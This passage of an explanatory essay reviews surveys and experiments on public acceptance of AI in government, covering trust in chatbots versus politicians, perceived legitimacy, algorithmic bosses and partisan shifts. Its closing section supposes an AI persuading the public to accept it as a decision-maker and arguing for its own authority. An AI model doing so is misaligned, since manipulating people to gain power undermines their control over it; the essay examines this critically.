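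By 2021, support appeared to have doubled. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* puts it at 51%. But The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* quotes the finding as support for "reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm". This combines two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes. The plan would also replace only some parliamentarians.

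The British answers suggest that the new question explains most of the rise in European support. In 2019, about a third of people in Britain favoured letting AI make important decisions, more than the European average. In 2021, 31% supported giving AI seats in parliament and 69% opposed it, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). British support had hardly changed, while the European figure had doubled. The two 2021 percentages add up to 100, so people who had never thought about the idea seem to have had no neutral answer to choose.

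The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people in dozens of countries about AI in a series called Global Dialogues. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* instead reports that 58% agree with the statement about better decisions. This looks like a mistake, since Agnew, the project's research director, also gives 37% for that statement, and Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38% for the fourth round.

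In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries were asked more directly about power. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 3.7% chose having an AI decide on their behalf as the way they would most like their community to make decisions. The table compares this with the other results.

| Survey | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Tech Insights, 2019 | Letting AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
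| European Tech Insights, 2021 | Fewer national parliamentarians, with an algorithm taking those seats | 51% in favour |
| Global Dialogues | Whether they trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives | 58% do |
| Global Dialogues | AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives | 37% agree |
| Global Dialogues | AI should override established rules or authorities "if it calculates a better outcome" | 28% agree |
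| Global Dialogues, round nine | An AI deciding for the community, as one of several arrangements | 3.7% chose it |

Roughly ten times as many people think AI could make better decisions than their representatives as want it to make those decisions. Even assuming AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Participants widely agreed that humans should decide because humans live with the results.

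The Global Dialogues are not a representative poll. The project recruits participants online, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. Younger people were the keenest on algorithms in the 2021 European survey, so the low figures are more surprising than they would be from an older sample.

### Trust in machines and distrust of officials

Comparisons like the 58% can't show how much people trust machines. Someone might rate a chatbot four out of ten for trustworthiness and a politician two. That person trusts the chatbot more, but trusts neither. If the politician's score fell to one, the gap would widen even though the person trusted the chatbot no more than before.

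The people behind the European surveys saw the results as signs of disillusionment with politics. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre in 2019, linked the result to growing mistrust of governments. In 2021, its academic director, Oscar Jonsson, spoke of a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

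Distrust of officials does not appear to be the main reason people support handing power to AI. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and AI that makes decisions instead of them. People in both countries preferred AI that helps, and those who trusted the government were more accepting of AI. The paper also cites earlier work in which people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics.

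Low trust in politicians doesn't seem to make people more willing to let AI decide. People may consider who would run the machine, and someone who thinks the government is corrupt has little reason to welcome an algorithm that the same government would buy and control. Some people may also be more trusting in general, of both politicians and software.

People are wary of AI companies too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust their chatbots to act in their best interests but don't trust the companies that make them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between ways of regulating AI. On average, respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms, but only by a few percentage points.

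In the ninth Global Dialogue, only 8.4% of people wanted a human to decide for their community on their behalf, so they weren't rejecting only machines. About half wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Almost half said one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. People also seem to want more influence over decisions, which a better decision-maker would not give them.

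### The same budget from three sources

Political scientists distinguish three reasons people might regard a decision as legitimate: they think they had a say, that the procedure was fair, or that the results are good. An AI acting on idealized values would rely mostly on the third, so it matters whether good results can make up for weakness in the other two.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) followed an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, which tested this question using the European Union's budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the EU divides its money. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the AI made proposals and politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same budget chart. The table shows how far the average ratings for the two AI versions differed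 from those for politicians alone, in points on a five-point scale.

| What people judged | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Whether the procedure was fair and appropriate | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Whether the decision would achieve its goals | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
| Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

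People approved less of the same budget when the AI decided alone. Good results may therefore not be enough to win people over, because their opinion of the results depended partly on who had produced them. They also had less confidence that the budget would achieve its goals, although machines are supposedly better at that.

Putting politicians back in charge of the final decision removed most of the penalty. It did not restore people's sense of having a say, even though that was already very low (1.9 out of 5) when politicians decided alone. People who think they have little influence over the EU can evidently feel they would have even less.

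The follow-up by Lünich and colleagues had a similar result. They asked 1,205 Germans about politicians choosing sites for wind turbines, either alone or with support from AI. People thought citizens had slightly less of a say when AI was involved, but rated the procedure and the results about the same either way. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security made no significant difference, so an emergency may not make people more willing to accept AI.

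Some systems could try to give people a say indirectly, by inferring their views from data such as social media posts. Lünich and colleagues note that earlier studies found no gain in perceived legitimacy from this kind of participation. This is a difficulty for machines meant to act on people's idealized values, because they too would infer what citizens would want without asking them. However, none of these experiments offered people a machine that accurately predicted their considered views, and people might see such a machine as more legitimate.

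### Better service and less control

Using AI to make government more efficient can raise trust and still leave people feeling powerless. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some described human officials doing the work, and others described AI taking over routine tasks and bringing clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added the risk that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

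Reading about the benefits of government use of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised the feeling of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. For instance, people agreed more strongly that anonymous forces made decisions affecting their lives. When the description also mentioned a risk, the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Roughly two-thirds of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

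Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government adopts AI because it works, and people like the faster service, but support falls once they learn what the government gave up to get it. This is a forecast, which the experiment only approximates by telling people about the risks straight away. People who had enjoyed quick tax refunds for five years might be more forgiving.

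The comparison is also biased, first towards AI and later towards human officials. Only the AI descriptions emphasised benefits, so trust may have risen because people like quicker service, whoever provides it. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". No one read about human officials whose decisions were secret or impossible to appeal. People would presumably hate that too, so the experiment can't show whether they mind it more from a machine.

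### Working for an algorithm

Supporters of automation often say that people will get used to it. A field experiment in early 2023 put this to the test with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It had three stages, and 1,502 workers completed the last of them:

1. Workers said how far they supported using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole. They also learned about two jobs, a dull one for $1 and a more prestigious one for $3.
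2. A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff gave each worker one of the jobs. The two jobs were secretly the same.
3. Several days after that, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers about public decisions again.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views on using algorithms in government decisions such as parole and food stamps, whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted or turned them down. They had clearly noticed the algorithm, because workers who had one as a boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know what they were capable of.

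One short job gives people little experience, and someone who loses their benefits because of an algorithm's decision might well draw wider conclusions. But the Rutgers surveys found a similar pattern. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. The share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Using AI didn't teach people much about it either. Daily users judged 49% of statements about AI correctly, about what they would get by guessing, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

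Surveys in six countries, published in 2025, found that people with good experiences of algorithms were more open to them. This is compatible with the field experiment, which assigned algorithmic bosses at random. In the surveys, people who already liked algorithms may have used them more and remembered the experience more fondly.

### What information changes

The Mechanical Turk job was also a test of whether reading expert comments changes people's views. Workers read eight comments by experts and judged their tone. Depending on the worker, the comments were mostly hopeful about AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Days later, workers who had read hopeful comments were more supportive of algorithms in public decisions. For example, they were 12 percentage points more likely than workers who had read about fashion to support using an algorithm to decide where to step up enforcement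 against illegal building. Critical comments lowered support on the same question by 8 points.

Workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading the hopeful comments, so they weren't just picking comments that confirmed their views. The comments that persuaded most people praised AI's accuracy or its potential to make workplaces safer. Few people chose the comments about human judges being tired or moody, so pointing out human flaws may be a poor way to persuade people to accept AI.

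However, information hardly changed workers' opinions on using algorithms in decisions about punishing individuals, such as whether to grant parole. Workers had already been least willing to accept algorithms for these decisions. A machine that blocks someone's choice also takes something away from a particular person, so opinions about overrides may be just as hard to change, although the experiment did not ask about them.

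In the six-country surveys, nationally representative samples chose between a human and an algorithm for ten decisions, most involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human. Reading a brief account of the data behind the algorithm cut that majority by 11 percentage points, while reading about the human's expertise increased it by only 3. When people read both, the majority shrank by 8 points, but most people still wanted a human in every case.

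These accounts described what the algorithm had learned from, not how often it was right. Bambauer and Risch varied accuracy, and 74% of people chose whichever decision-maker made fewer errors. But people may pick the more accurate decision-maker without thinking it has the right to decide, as they may also have done in Bigman and Gray's choice between a doctor and a computer.

### A swap between the parties

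Political loyalty can also change people's minds about AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. In the 2023 field experiment, Democratic and Republican workers had not differed significantly in their views on algorithms in government.

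The White House changed hands between the two Rutgers surveys, which is the obvious explanation for why Republicans' trust in AI rose and Democrats' fell, though the surveys can't confirm it. Since AI itself did not become more trustworthy for one party and less so for the other, people were probably partly judging the politicians and business leaders they associate with it. If so, acceptance of an AI in government could shift with every election, even if the system stayed the same.

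Views on regulation were steadier. In 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people wanted AI regulated. People may agree that AI should be controlled even if they disagree about whether those now in charge of it can be trusted.

### Acceptance won by persuasion

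If eight comments can shift opinion for several days, an AI that argues its own case could presumably shift it further. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it affected behavior as well as stated opinions. A company or government that wanted the public to accept an AI decision-maker could use the AI itself to persuade them.

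Approval won this way would be weak evidence that the machine deserved it, because approval is useful evidence only if people would withhold it from a bad system. To use invented numbers, suppose that without a campaign the public would approve 80% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. Someone who started out thinking a system was as likely to be good as bad could then be 73% sure it was good once the public approved. If a brilliant campaign raised those rates to 95% and 90%, the same person could be only 51% sure. The better a persuader is at winning approval for good and bad systems alike, the weaker the evidence that approval provides.

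The same problem affects perceived legitimacy. A persuasive AI could convince people that it has the right to decide, even if nothing changed about who controls it, whether people can appeal, or whether it serves them well. An AI arguing for its own authority would also have an interest in the outcome, unlike the experts whose comments the workers read.

People are often persuaded because they have learned something true, and defenders of idealized values are interested in this kind of change. But true statements can move people in either direction, depending on who selects them. In the field experiment, experts made both the hopeful and the critical comments, and the researchers decided which workers saw which.

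A fairer test would have an equally capable AI argue the case against the machine and let people hear both sides. The researchers could then ask people again months later and check whether those offered an easy way to take the power back had used it.
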